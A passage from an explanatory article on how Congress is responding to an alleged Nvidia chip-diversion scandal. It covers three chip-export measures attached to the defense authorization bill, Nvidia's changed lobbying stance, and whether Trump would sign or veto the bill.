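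Some members want to go beyond investigating. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. This is a strong threat because the department cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. But BIS is part of Commerce, and smuggling would become easier if the cut reduced funding for BIS inspectors. Van Hollen would do better to withhold money from Lutnick's office.

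According to Mollman, lawmakers have also raised the possibility of taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. Moving the controls to another department would take a new law, which Trump could veto. Congress can remove a cabinet secretary through impeachment, but conviction requires two-thirds of the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Some Republicans have grown more critical of Commerce. Tom Cotton, the Intelligence Committee chairman, told *60 Minutes* on December 6 that something had gone "badly wrong" at the department and that Congress had to find out who was responsible, though he did not say that Lutnick should go.

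### Three chip bills and one defense bill

While the committees investigate, Congress is close to changing the law. Lawmakers have attached three chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often use it to pass measures that might fail on their own.

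The AI Overwatch Act is the best known of the three. Jim Banks leads the effort in the Senate, and Brian Mast introduced the House version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, has backed language in the bill to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centers.

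The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Cotton introduced it in the Senate in 2025, and Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China by foreign manufacturers such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to allow the work with American permission.

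Warren supports all three. She summarized the second by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". On November 23 she said Huang's return made it more urgent to pass such bills and to keep Nvidia from lobbying to defeat them, The Straits Times reported. The same day, Jeffries asked for "ironclad" export controls in the defense bill, according to Kight and colleagues.

The three measures were moving well before the scandal. In July, Banks secured a place for the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), and Beijing protested that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By November 10, lawmakers and advocates considered passage more likely because of the news about Huang and Alice Huang (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy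 Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

Scott removed the last major obstacle inside Congress on December 3, when he signaled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Both chambers must still pass the combined bill.

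### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia used to oppose this kind of legislation. In 2025, with the White House's support, it lobbied to remove an earlier Banks proposal from the defense bill. That proposal, the Gain AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration as recently as September 2026 to remove or weaken the new chip provisions.

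At the December 3 hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang's apparent change of mind puts less of Nvidia's business at risk than it would have a year ago. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there, so a ban on Blackwells would affect only sales it might hope to make in future.

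Nvidia has also moved toward accepting chip tracking. On November 30 it announced an expanded export control program (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal wrote that the company will require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing power to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That makes it difficult for Nvidia to argue that tracking is unworkable. The company could still prefer its own program to a legal requirement, since it can change the program at any time.

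Others still object to the chip provisions in the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that they would harm the American AI chip industry and should be left out. ASML also has more to lose than Nvidia, because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

### Would the bills have stopped the chips?

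The bills would affect the routes by which China gets computing power very differently.

| Bill | Diversion through a company like Megaspeed | Licensed sales to China | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Little direct effect | Bans Blackwells; gives Congress a chance to block other licenses | Restricts it |
| Chip Security Act | Could expose it | Could show where licensed chips end up | No effect |
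| MATCH Act | No effect | No effect | No effect |

If Megaspeed diverted chips, which it denies, the Chip Security Act would have had the best chance of catching it. Regular inventory checks would have required Megaspeed to account for the boxed chips that American officials found in Malaysia. Location tracking alone might not have helped, because a boxed chip has no power and cannot transmit its location.

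The bill's effect would depend largely on how Commerce wrote the rules. The bill leaves a choice between tracking and inventory monitoring to the department, which many of the bill's supporters accuse of mishandling Megaspeed. Companies will also try to influence the details. According to Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, Teter testified that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out and that he shared drafts with Alibaba and ByteDance.

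The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwells to China, but it would not have banned the H200 sales that Trump approved. Nvidia is already barred from selling Blackwells there, so the Act would mainly stop Trump from changing that policy, which Huang wants him to do. But a ban of exactly 18 months that started this December would end in June 2028, while Trump was still president.

For H200s, Congress would have had 30 days to object, but the president could have vetoed the objection. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, any measure Congress passes to block an executive action must go to the president to be signed or vetoed. Congress reviews large foreign arms sales in much the same way, and in 2019 Trump vetoed its attempts to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A president who has personally negotiated a chip sale would presumably veto an attempt to stop it.

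The review period would still have mattered, because Congress would have known about the licenses before the chips shipped. Mast published the licensing records only in November, at least six months after BIS approved the sales. With earlier notice, members could have asked about the Chinese intermediaries' empty offices while there was still time to attach conditions.

The AI Overwatch Act would overlap on remote access with the interim final rule that Commerce issued in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes that rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Such a rule can take effect or be withdrawn without a vote in Congress, as when Commerce withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, so a law would be much harder to undo.

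The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which addresses Thomas Massie's objection that China will build its own chips anyway. If China does so quickly, restrictions on Nvidia will matter less every year. Restricting the machines would slow China down, although the bill depends heavily on cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments. It would not have affected Megaspeed, the licenses or rented chips.

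### Whether Trump will sign

The White House helped Nvidia defeat the Gain AI Act in 2025, but its position on this year's measures is less clear. Darrell West, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump will have to accept them because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. He expects a bargain in which Trump keeps Huang at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chips. Both spoke to Marketplace, a public radio program, for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

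West exaggerates slightly in saying that Trump has to sign. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, with the required two-thirds majorities. The chip measures have enough bipartisan support that Congress might do so again, but members would have to stay in Washington over the holidays to vote.

The defense bill could also stall over the SAVE America Act, a contested bill on voting rules that has nothing to do with chips. The version that the House passed on July 22 included that act and authorized about $1.15 trillion, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

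Trump could also block the defense bill by leaving it unsigned if it reaches him after about December 22. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and if Congress has adjourned for good by then, an unsigned bill does not become law. This Congress ends on January 3, so it would have no chance to override him. Democrats could pass the chip measures again in 2027, but they would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
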